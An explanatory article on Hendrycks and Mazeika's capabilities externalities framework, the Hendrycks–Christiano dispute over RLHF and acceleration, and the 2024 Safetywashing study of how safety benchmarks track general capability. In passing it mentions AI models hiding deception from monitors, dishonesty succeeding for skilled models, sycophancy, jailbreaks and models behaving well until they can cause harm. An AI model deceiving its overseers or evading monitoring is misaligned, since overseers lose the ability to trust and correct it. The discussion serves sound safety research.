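# Hendrycks's capabilities externalities framework and the 2024 safetywashing study

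## The case for safety research that does not advance general capabilities

AI safety research is the branch of machine learning that tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. In much of this work, researchers pick a property, such as how often a model resists an attack, devise a test for it, and count a higher score as progress. This score, called a safety metric, can rise because the model has become safer in the specific respect the test measures, or because it has become better at nearly everything, including the test.

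Improving a model's general capabilities can reduce some risks and increase others. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and foresees more of the consequences of its actions, but it can also do more damage when somebody misuses it or when its own goals are wrong. A better safety score therefore doesn't necessarily mean less risk. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of a later textbook, gives the example of a language model whose improved reasoning makes it better at avoiding harmful answers but may also make it better at deceiving people.

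In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, machine learning researchers then at UC Berkeley and the University of Illinois, asked that safety work make AI systems safer without also making them more generally capable. They called the unwanted gains *capabilities externalities*, after the economic term for side effects, such as pollution, that fall on people outside a transaction. They worried that people pursuing safety might bring existential risks ("x-risks") closer, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. In 2024, Hendrycks and a larger group at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested whether safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, measure anything distinct from general capability.

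### The 2021 roadmap

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of the rule, listed open research problems in four areas. Robustness is a model's ability to withstand adversaries and unusual events. Monitoring covers ways to help people notice problems early, including detecting strange inputs, making a model's stated confidence trustworthy, and finding functions hidden in a model. Alignment research tries to give systems objectives that match human values and to have them pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety concerns the model's surroundings, for instance using machine learning to detect cyberattacks or to give political leaders better forecasts.

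Hendrycks and colleagues had already made part of the later argument when they chose to focus on cases where "greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety", or where the problems would otherwise get harder during the decade. They cited evidence that larger language models repeat more misconceptions, and that larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained for it. If abilities appear unexpectedly, developers have more difficulty knowing what they are releasing. A model that plans well could also hide its deception from the people monitoring it.

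A researcher who chooses problems this way will work on things that general progress is unlikely to fix, but may still use a method that speeds up general progress. The roadmap includes no check for this, and some of its proposals look risky by the later standard. They include systems that could philosophise at an expert level, starting with philosophy olympiad problems, and systems that could forecast geopolitical events and suggest considerations that decision-makers had missed. A system that does either well is probably good at reasoning in general.

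The 2022 paper keeps both ideas but restricts them. It says work on machine philosophy should use existing capabilities and avoid advancing general research or truth-finding ability. It calls work on better political judgement "tentative", and less attractive if its capabilities externalities prove hard to avoid. The roadmap had also put honest and truthful outputs under one heading, while the later paper separates them.

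One thing that changed in between was the audience. In a co-written forum post, Hendrycks explained that the roadmap was framed for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. This may or may not also explain why the rule is missing. The post is part of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, whose three pillars are "minimal capabilities externalities", learning from the precedents of machine learning research, and attending to institutions as well as technology.

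### From a safety metric to a balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika use *general capabilities* to mean abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, multi-step decision-making in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. The restriction to typical tasks matters because the no free lunch theorem in learning theory shows that no learning method beats any other on average across all mathematically definable tasks, so ability at every task would be an empty notion. Skill in one narrow application, such as climate modelling, does not count as a general capability.

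They then argue that intelligence can help or harm safety, drawing on an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. If intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, then a model's becoming more intelligent does not show that it has become safer.

A researcher who wants to beat model A on a safety metric can build model B, which scores higher on the metric but is no more capable in general, or model C, which is higher on both. B and C may score equally well on the safety metric, but C's gain in general capabilities is a capabilities externality. Since extra capability can help or harm, C's effect on overall safety is much less clear than B's. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that capabilities are not bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them.

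Cases like model C are common because improving capabilities can improve safety, and vice versa. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent that understands the world better is more capable and less likely to cause unforeseen side effects. Conversely, researchers who try to make a model follow its users' wishes may simply make it better at its tasks.

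This argument leads to two possible standards for safety research. The milder one is that a method should improve the *safety-capabilities balance* (loosely, a safety-capabilities ratio) by doing more for safety than for general capabilities. The stricter one, for researchers who want to be more precautionary, is that a method should avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A technique that made a model much harder to attack and slightly better at reasoning would meet the milder standard but fail the stricter one.

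Behind both standards is a thought about what would have happened anyway. Plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so whatever safety comes from that work will arrive without help from safety researchers. Their own contribution is the improvement beyond it, or *differential safety progress*. (To the objection that some safety problems need more capable models first, the authors reply that many neglected ones do not.)

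Under Hendrycks's framework, researchers should report how much a method improves its safety metric and how it affects some correlate of general capabilities. Suggested correlates are reward in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These measurements are easy to make and would catch many instances of model C. They would catch less of what happens after publication, because a technique that leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged in the original experiment can still give someone else the idea for a stronger model.

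### The anomaly detection example

Anomaly detection identifies inputs that are unlike those a model was trained on, so that the system can alert a person or fall back on a cautious default. A detector scores each input by how unusual it is. Researchers commonly grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

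Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted ImageNet classifiers by accuracy and by AUROC, a measure of anomaly detection, and the two rose together among ordinary models. A researcher could therefore report better anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier. But extending the trend line to perfect accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. Given one anomalous image and one ordinary image, the detector would still rank the ordinary one as more anomalous in roughly one pair out of eight. To do better, researchers have to improve detection beyond what accuracy alone predicts, and the same plot shows that they can improve it without a substantial gain in accuracy.

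Much work on anomaly detection keeps the trained model fixed and looks for a better way to get a warning from it, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains a detector on varied real-world anomalies, which also makes it better at spotting kinds it has never seen. The 88% figure is an extrapolation, and a new kind of classifier might depart from the trend. Still, it seems a good enough reason not to wait for accuracy to solve the problem.

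The example also gives "balance" a more exact meaning than the authors' talk of a ratio. Write *t*(*c*) for the detection score that the trend line predicts at accuracy *c*. A model with accuracy *c* and detection score *s* then has a lead over the trend of

*s* − *t*(*c*).

A model that moves along the trend line keeps a lead of zero, no matter how much *s* increases. A method makes differential safety progress if it increases the lead, and it meets the stricter standard if it also leaves *c* about the same. A literal ratio, *s* divided by *c*, would be a worse measure because, unless the trend line passed through the origin, the ratio would change as a model moved along the line, even though the balance between safety and capabilities had not changed. Hendrycks and Mazeika give neither formula, but the lead is closer to their stated aim of improving safety more than it would have improved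 by default.

### Truthfulness and human preferences

Some goals that sound like pure safety turn out to contain a good deal of general capability, and here the authors' advice is to take the goal apart. Truthfulness is their clearest case. They split it into three properties:

- *Accuracy* is having correct beliefs about the world.
- *Calibration* is having the right degree of confidence: of the days on which a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70%.
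- *Honesty* is asserting only what one holds to be true.

Honesty is distinct from accuracy. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and reports that date is honest but inaccurate. If it has learned the right date but reports a different one, it is dishonest despite having accurate information. Improving accuracy increases general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika steer safety researchers towards calibration and honesty.

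Hendrycks wrote in the forum post that he and his co-author chose honesty as the narrower target for this reason. He saw little evidence that honesty improves by default as models grow more capable, and thought that dishonesty might even work better for a model skilled enough to get away with it. Honesty research could still advance capabilities, however. A tool that detects lies might also uncover knowledge that a model has but does not use, and somebody could exploit that to draw more advanced behaviour out of it.

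Hendrycks and Mazeika's treatment of human preferences is more contentious because it concerns what became a standard way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika say this mostly captures *task preferences*, such as which summary reads better, which answer is more useful or which code works, though many researchers regard it as teaching a model human values. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them across a wide range of tasks also makes it smarter. Companies had long collected similar feedback to improve search, advertising and translation, and that was not considered safety research.

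Hendrycks recommends modelling ethical concepts instead of task preferences. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and normative factors, which are considerations that bear on whether an act is right, such as impartiality or a parent's special obligations to a child. Such information is of little use for writing code or condensing an article. Hendrycks also expects these values to hold up better than task preferences if the world changes drastically. Keeping this work separate from general capabilities takes some care, because applying an ethical theory that judges acts by their consequences requires predicting those consequences, and a researcher could easily end up building a better general predictor. To avoid this, he proposes using whatever predictive ability models already have. Critics can fairly reply that ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine,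 an objection Hendrycks lists.

### The rule as a questionnaire

To help researchers apply these ideas to their own safety papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up an *X-Risk Sheet* of fifteen questions. Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of these ask for written answers, and the other four are checkboxes, where a tick counts as some, but not decisive, evidence against the work.

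They also filled in sheets for five existing papers. One introduced a leading form of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small worst-case changes so that it learns to withstand them. That paper's sheet follows.

| Question | Why it is there | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 9. How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | To make authors state the case for a better balance | The method lowers accuracy on normal inputs and raises training costs considerably, while it reduces a real security weakness |
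| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | To make authors argue against themselves | This paper does not, though other research found that adversarial training improved pretrained language models |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that belong to ordinary capabilities research? | A tick suggests a clear externality | No tick |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions? | A tick suggests a clear externality | No tick |
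| 13. In humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | People are the general intelligences we already have, so their abilities hint at what goes with intelligence | No tick |
| 14. Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | A tick suggests relatively high externalities | No tick |

Adversarial training easily meets the rule against advancing general capabilities, because it makes classifiers less accurate. However, Question 8 on the sheet asks whether the work trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value, and that box is ticked because companies under competitive pressure tend to leave such methods out. The paper acknowledges that most image classifiers in real use do without adversarial training. Under this framework, the ideal method leaves general capabilities unchanged rather than lowering them.

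The sheet for another of the five papers shows how much the answers depend on judgement. Hendrycks, Mazeika and others built a set of 25 text-based adventure games, with every action labelled for its morality, to test whether game-playing agents behave decently. To run the experiments in reasonable time, they altered a widely used software library so that it generated text from a language model more efficiently. Under question 10 they admit that this contributes to capabilities research. They still leave the box for question 12 empty, although "efficiency" is on its list, because similar tools already existed and the extra effect was small. That is a sensible enough answer, but authors assess their own work on this sheet, and most could find a similar reason to discount most externalities.

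### A version in a government grant programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) applied a similar rule to public funding in February 2023, when it invited proposals for research on safe machine learning systems. The programme, a partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, planned to spend $20 million over two years. The opening of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) follows the 2021 roadmap almost phrase for phrase, describing AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". NSF excludes proposals in which the gain in safety is mainly "a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

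*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the programme, says that its terms explicitly put research with high capabilities externalities out of scope. A commenter disagreed, reading the clause as excluding only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. On that reading, the clause might well allow work that improves a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in), or that yields insights into how models work which are more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe.

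The commenter has the stronger argument. The NSF clause concerns how a project improves safety, while Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule also takes into account its effect on general capabilities. A tool for inspecting a model's internal workings could satisfy the clause by making the model safer directly, while also helping engineers build a much more capable successor. NSF requires applicants to define their notion of safety, explain why it matters for the system at hand and validate their techniques, but it does not require the second of the two measurements, an estimate of the work's effect on general capabilities. The clause does exclude the plainest form of model C, in which the only safety contribution is a more accurate system.

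NSF announced the first $10.9 million for eleven projects, including one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison on detecting data from outside the normal distribution, also known as anomaly detection. The call for proposals' concern with accuracy came up again in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a February 2025 workshop. In it, investigators from the programme and other safety researchers observed that high accuracy had traditionally been the key requirement for learning algorithms, and urged that safety become a top design objective. Adversarial training would probably not have qualified for a grant, despite its empty boxes, because NSF had also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

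## The case for accepting some capability gains

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that people wrongly treat AI capabilities and AI alignment as separate directions, when "they're almost the same thing". He said that progress on capabilities had made systems safer, and vice versa. In the comments on a forum post, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Hendrycks defended his rule against Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team applying it to language models.

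Christiano disagreed with Altman. He wrote that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching strong systems sooner does not improve safety, he argued, because weak ones were never going to kill everyone. He granted that a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading a situation, but he thought such errors were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. He and Hendrycks agree on this much but disagree about safety work that has capability gains as a side effect, which Christiano thinks researchers should usually do anyway.

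### Fixing the problems people already have

Machine learning researchers make much of their progress by solving problems that exist now, and Christiano expects safety to advance the same way. But present-day safety problems are usually commercial problems too. Unreliable models are useless for many applications, so making them robust in practice makes them easier to sell. Companies such as Google hesitate to release a model that confidently states falsehoods, so progress on honesty also has commercial value. Christiano thinks it would clearly be a mistake for researchers to refuse all such work, because they would give up the realistic approaches to safety and delay AI only slightly.

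His main example is his own work. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalled that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in the deeper difficulties, such as a person's inability to foresee an action's consequences, or a model that behaves well until it can do harm too fast for anyone to stop it. He built a simple version of this training partly so that people would start working on its failures. More ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, reuse its parts.

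Christiano also worried that a safety community that avoided anything useful would have little engineering experience when it needed to implement a complicated safety method. He compared leaving AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

Christiano did not, however, regard every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that does not give users information it has. Avoiding that failure is close to what Hendrycks means by honesty. Unlike Hendrycks, Christiano would not drop the project just because it also made the model more useful.

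### Putting a price on acceleration

Christiano's case depends on safety research speeding up AI progress only slightly, and he offered rough numbers. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capabilities externalities, he expected they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. If dangerous systems were ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring them about five weeks closer. He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

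He then compared two pieces of work. One produces 1 unit of safety and 0 units of capabilities, the other 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where a unit is an advance that takes a similar amount of labour to find. Anyone ranking them by the ratio of safety to capabilities has to choose the first, since its ratio is infinite and the second's is 10. The stricter of Hendrycks and Mazeika's two standards, avoiding externalities altogether, also favours the first. Christiano prefers the second, and proposes to value research by

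safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is the number of units of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The first piece of work is worth 1 whatever *X* is, and the second is worth 10 − *X*. The second is therefore better whenever *X* is below 9. If *X* were 20, it would be worth −10, and it would be better not to do it at all.

The milder standard can also favour the second piece of work. In the anomaly detection example, a method made differential safety progress if it increased a model's lead over the trend line. Suppose that each unit of capabilities ordinarily brings *k* units of safety. The second piece of work then increases the lead by 10 − *k* and the first by 1, so the milder standard, read this way, favours the second if *k* is below 9. The two formulas have the same shape, but *k* is the safety that would have come anyway, while *X* is the harm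 done by having less time to prepare, so a method can be well above the trend and still leave too little time to prepare.

Nobody in the exchange estimated *X* directly. The closest estimate comes from a reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, in which the AI safety company Conjecture attacked Christiano's reasoning. The reply put the harm from capabilities externalities at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, and then nearer 1%, because better hardware, experience with products and the training of new people also bring advanced AI closer. If the same percentages held for Christiano's second piece of work, the harm would be between 0.1 and 1 unit, below the 9 units at which the choice flips. The reply added that abandoning 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, since researchers would crowd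 into the remaining topics. These figures are guesses, but the harm would have to be at least nine times the upper estimate to reverse the ranking.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Hendrycks thought the harm was large in the case of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He believed this work was instrumental in OpenAI releasing its public chatbot, ChatGPT, far earlier than it otherwise would have. Google then became much more competitive in AI, and many billions of dollars flowed into the field. If he is right, this one safety project sped up AI more than Christiano's average would suggest for the whole community.

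Christiano blamed the release. OpenAI had made ChatGPT available to anybody at its own expense, and the publicity followed from that. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had trained a very similar conversational agent long before and used it for research almost without publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. People should object when a laboratory deliberately generates hype, he argued, and leave alone the research that makes products work. (He was not certain that OpenAI had done so deliberately.)

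Altman's account of the launch gives Christiano some support. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months, and Altman had expected one of them to build a good chatbot with it. None did, so OpenAI built its own. Evidently the model alone was not enough to set off a race. But InstructGPT may still deserve some blame, because the same line of work probably made that model more useful. Training and release could both have been necessary, and if so, the ten-month gap is little help in dividing the blame between them.

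A commenter on Christiano's RLHF post sided with Hendrycks, equating ChatGPT with roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities and crediting most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the model only modestly over a version trained to imitate good examples, and that imitating good dialogues would have had much the same effect on the public. He argued that ChatGPT attracted attention because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that critics who attribute so much to one cause end up explaining far more than 100% of what happened once they add OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's investment and Google's decisions.

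The commenter's better point was that people who worked on RLHF had defended it inconsistently, both as important work that might otherwise not happen and as harmless because somebody else would soon have done it. Both defenses can hold if the work happened somewhat earlier than it otherwise would have and the head start helped safety more than capabilities. Christiano believes something like this. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

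### Objections that the 2022 paper answers

Hendrycks and Mazeika had touched on the subject of this exchange in their 2022 paper, where they answer three objections. One is that researchers must advance capabilities such as reasoning and truth-finding to study some long-term safety problems. Altman expresses a version of this view when he says that progress on capabilities is what has let OpenAI make its systems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will build stronger models without safety researchers' help, and that safety researchers can then use them.

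Christiano agrees with most of this answer. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, so he accepts that stronger models help, but he sees little reason to build them sooner. He thinks most of the value of studying them early comes from making easy discoveries, which someone could make just as well later, and that researchers have an incentive to overrate being first. He would rather they did what works on current models and prepared for the next ones, and he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for moving sooner unpersuasive. I think the two men nearly agree about scaling up for the sake of safety.

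Another argument for moving early is that it reduces capability overhang, the abilities a model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. If developers leave them untapped, the public underestimates AI for longer and then faces a more abrupt change. Altman made a related case for releasing weak systems early, while the stakes are low. In Christiano's illustrative example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous systems only half a year closer, because growth in investment and computing still takes time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If time close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety work, the loss and gain cancel out. Even so, he thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture correctly objected that drawing out hidden abilities is itself a way of discovering capabilities,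 but Christiano had already accounted for this effect.

The next objection comes from laboratories that trust their own motives and so conclude they must build strong AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and add that even a team that managed it might reduce risk more by spending the resources on safety. They do not consider a laboratory that wants only to stay near the front to influence how others behave. Their doubt about keeping a large lead does not apply to that plan.

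Finally, safety work might make people feel safer than they are, so that companies deploy dangerous models earlier. This objection would apply even to research with no capabilities externalities. The paper answers briefly that many companies have no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, and that the field should stay on guard in future. Christiano replied more fully to a version of the objection aimed at RLHF, that it hides a model's faults without fixing them. He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study the faults there. If researchers withheld RLHF, he expected developers to patch the visible problems by cruder means rather than look for a deep solution.

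### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on how a small capability gain affects later progress. Conjecture argued that early gains have large consequences later because progress is roughly exponential for a time, and that the accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano does. Exponential growth doesn't support the first claim. If somebody suddenly doubles the level of capability, every later milestone arrives one doubling time sooner. The gap in capability widens, but the amount of time lost stays the same. (Under faster-than-exponential growth, the result could differ.) On the second claim, Christiano's figure of less than 1% already covers all safety researchers together.

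A low average can still hide a few large exceptions. Another commenter under the Altman transcript thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned with safety, and cited Christiano's work on human feedback. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than spending money on larger models. He thought that to the extent safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by pushing for scale, most of all with GPT-3, which some of them had deliberately pursued as a big advance in capabilities. If so, GPT-3 is a poor example of a side effect of safety work, though it still sped up AI.

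Christiano and Hendrycks also define capabilities differently. Christiano counts anything that makes AI products more valuable, at least when he is working out what the rule would forbid, and complains that people use the word too loosely. Hendrycks counts only broadly useful abilities of the kind listed on the X-Risk Sheet. He concedes that safety has commercial value and could therefore hasten AI a little, but argues that by that standard even talking about existential risk would be suspect, since it draws attention to AI. Under his narrower definition, most research on adversarial robustness, transparency and anomaly detection has no general capabilities externalities, and he could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research.

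Hendrycks would use measurements to decide what belongs on his list of general capabilities. In his view, if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should move on. Using measurements makes the rule workable, but it leaves out the commercial route by which Christiano expects most safety work to speed up AI. Hendrycks's complaint about InstructGPT relies partly on that route, because the damage he describes is competition and investment. His objection is consistent with his rule, since following instructions is on his list, but he cannot assume that work outside the list would never set off a similar rush.

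Hendrycks and Christiano still disagree about whether researchers can weigh these tradeoffs honestly. Hendrycks accepts that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but still thinks researchers should aim for minimal externalities. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an action right and the procedure a person should use to choose one. Someone who wants the best outcome may do better by never lying than by calculating the consequences each time, because the calculation is easy to bias. Safety researchers, he argues, face uncertainty, competition and strong incentives to conclude that their work is worth its side effects. Christiano replied that most of the good arguments for firm moral rules don't apply here, and that he had yet to see a reasonable calculation supporting so much emphasis on externalities.

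Evidence about the incentives is thin. Conjecture cited venture capital, prestige and the excitement around new models as rewards for advancing capabilities. A commenter who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind and at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, said this did not match his experience at either place, though people can't reliably report their own biases. Christiano's rule requires someone to estimate *X*, often a researcher whose project looks better if *X* is low. Hendrycks's rule requires a measurement of general capabilities instead, which is harder to skew, provided the researcher does not also get to choose a convenient measure.

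## How the 2024 study tested safety benchmarks and what it found

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed a standard measure of general capabilities for language models and compared it with common safety benchmarks. The study covered dozens of models and benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of the twelve authors, had plotted one such comparison, for anomaly detection, in their 2022 paper. The study came out in July 2024, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it later that year.

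### Where the word comes from

Safetywashing means presenting capability gains as safety progress. A company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, and announce this as a safety improvement, although larger models score higher on that benchmark anyway. Ren and colleagues use the word for honest confusion as well as deliberate misrepresentation.

The term "safetywashing" is older than the study. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment. He gave the example of the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. In AI, he pointed to a new company that planned to train models to use every programming interface and called this the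 "safest path to general intelligence". A commenter remembered hearing the term often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl probably didn't coin it. A few months later, *Beware safety-washing*, a post on another forum, urged readers to call out organisations for safetywashing.

Hendrycks told Scholl that he and Mazeika had introduced the X-Risk Sheet for this reason. The sheets reminded another commenter of the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. The commenter worried that the sheets would increase safetywashing, since almost any AI paper can claim some remote benefit for safety. The 2024 study relies much less on what authors think of their own work.

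### A single score for general ability

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The models came from families that anyone could download, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon, and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers left out most closed models for technical reasons. In a side comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o was clearly ahead of every open model they had tested, so the results describe the open models of mid-2024, not the strongest systems of that time.

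To measure general ability they used twelve capability benchmarks. Among them are MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics, MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The authors rescaled each benchmark so that the models' average was 0 and every benchmark had the same spread. Then they combined the twelve results into one *capabilities score* for each model,

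*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight.

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, gives more weight to benchmarks that tend to rise and fall with the others. A reader of the forum summary *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) asked why a plain average would not be enough. Adam Khoja, the co-author who posts as adamk, answered that the method is a kind of weighted average with better-chosen weights, and that a plain average would probably give very similar results.

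The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in chat models' results and 78.3% in base models'. Most of the differences between models across the twelve benchmarks therefore reflect some models being better at nearly everything, and the rest reflect particular strengths and weaknesses. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest on this component, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56. A score of 0 is the group average, so a score only shows how a model compares with the others.

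### Comparing two rankings

The authors next ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% when the rankings are identical, −100% when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

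where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 80% therefore leaves room for some neighbouring models to swap places. It doesn't mean that capability accounts for 80% of the safety score.

The study calls this figure the *capabilities correlation*. Because it depends on which twelve benchmarks go into the capabilities score, the study added a second measure, the *compute correlation*, which compares the safety ranking with a ranking by the amount of calculation used in training (training compute). Where developers had not published this amount, the study estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Compute figures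 were obtained for 21 of the 26 chat models. The capabilities score and training compute agree closely, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

As an example of a high correlation, the authors note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average for chat models, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure correlates with them about as strongly as they do with each other. The authors treat correlations below 40% as low.

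A high correlation with capability is not quite enough for safetywashing, because the correlation is based on rankings, which ignore the size of the differences between scores. If every model scores between 70% and 71%, no company can advertise much of an improvement, even if the more capable models score higher. The authors therefore consider a benchmark most open to abuse when its scores also rise steeply with capability.

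### The results

The table gives the capabilities correlations of eleven benchmarks for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. For attacks, they counted the share that failed, and on WMDP, they gave a model a lower score the more questions it answered correctly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
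| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in 80 conversations, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models' answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions, in multiple-choice form | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 77.7% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
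| ANLI | Judging whether one statement follows from another, on examples chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the context does not settle the answer | −37.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

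MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are commonly used to measure alignment, in the sense of how well models give people answers they like. Their results fit Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier claim that users prefer smarter models. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, despite having no training in conversation.

The study's list of safety benchmarks includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check themselves. GPQA's creators made its questions very hard to test ways for experts to get truthful information from systems that know more than the experts do. But a model's own accuracy on such questions is an ordinary measure of capability. "Safetywashing" argues that much research called scalable oversight has drifted into raising scores in mathematics and question answering.

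At the other end of the table, more capable chat models were more sycophantic, and the correlation for base models, −65.6%, is almost the same. WMDP's negative correlation follows from its design, because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed. It is still useful for judging methods that remove dangerous knowledge or stop a model from using it. For jailbreaks, the correlation is weak among chat models but −79.2% among base models, perhaps because a more capable model that hasn't been trained to refuse is better at carrying out harmful requests.

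Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. The authors did not test benchmarks for anomaly detection, transparency or hidden backdoors, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

### How much depends on the choice of test

The same safety property could have a high or a low correlation depending on how researchers tested it. BBQ's ambiguous questions have a correlation of −37.3%, but a second set, in which the context settles the answer, has a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's creators meant the second set as a comparison, to check whether a model can read the passage, yet Google DeepMind reported results on it as safety results for its Gemma models. This is the study's best example of a company using a benchmark in a way its creators had not intended.

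TruthfulQA's correlation with general capabilities changes just as much depending on how the test is run and scored. When models write their own answers and a judge scores them only on whether they are true, the correlation for chat models falls from 81.2% to 32.8%. A model can do well on this version by declining to comment. If the judge also requires the answers to be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%.

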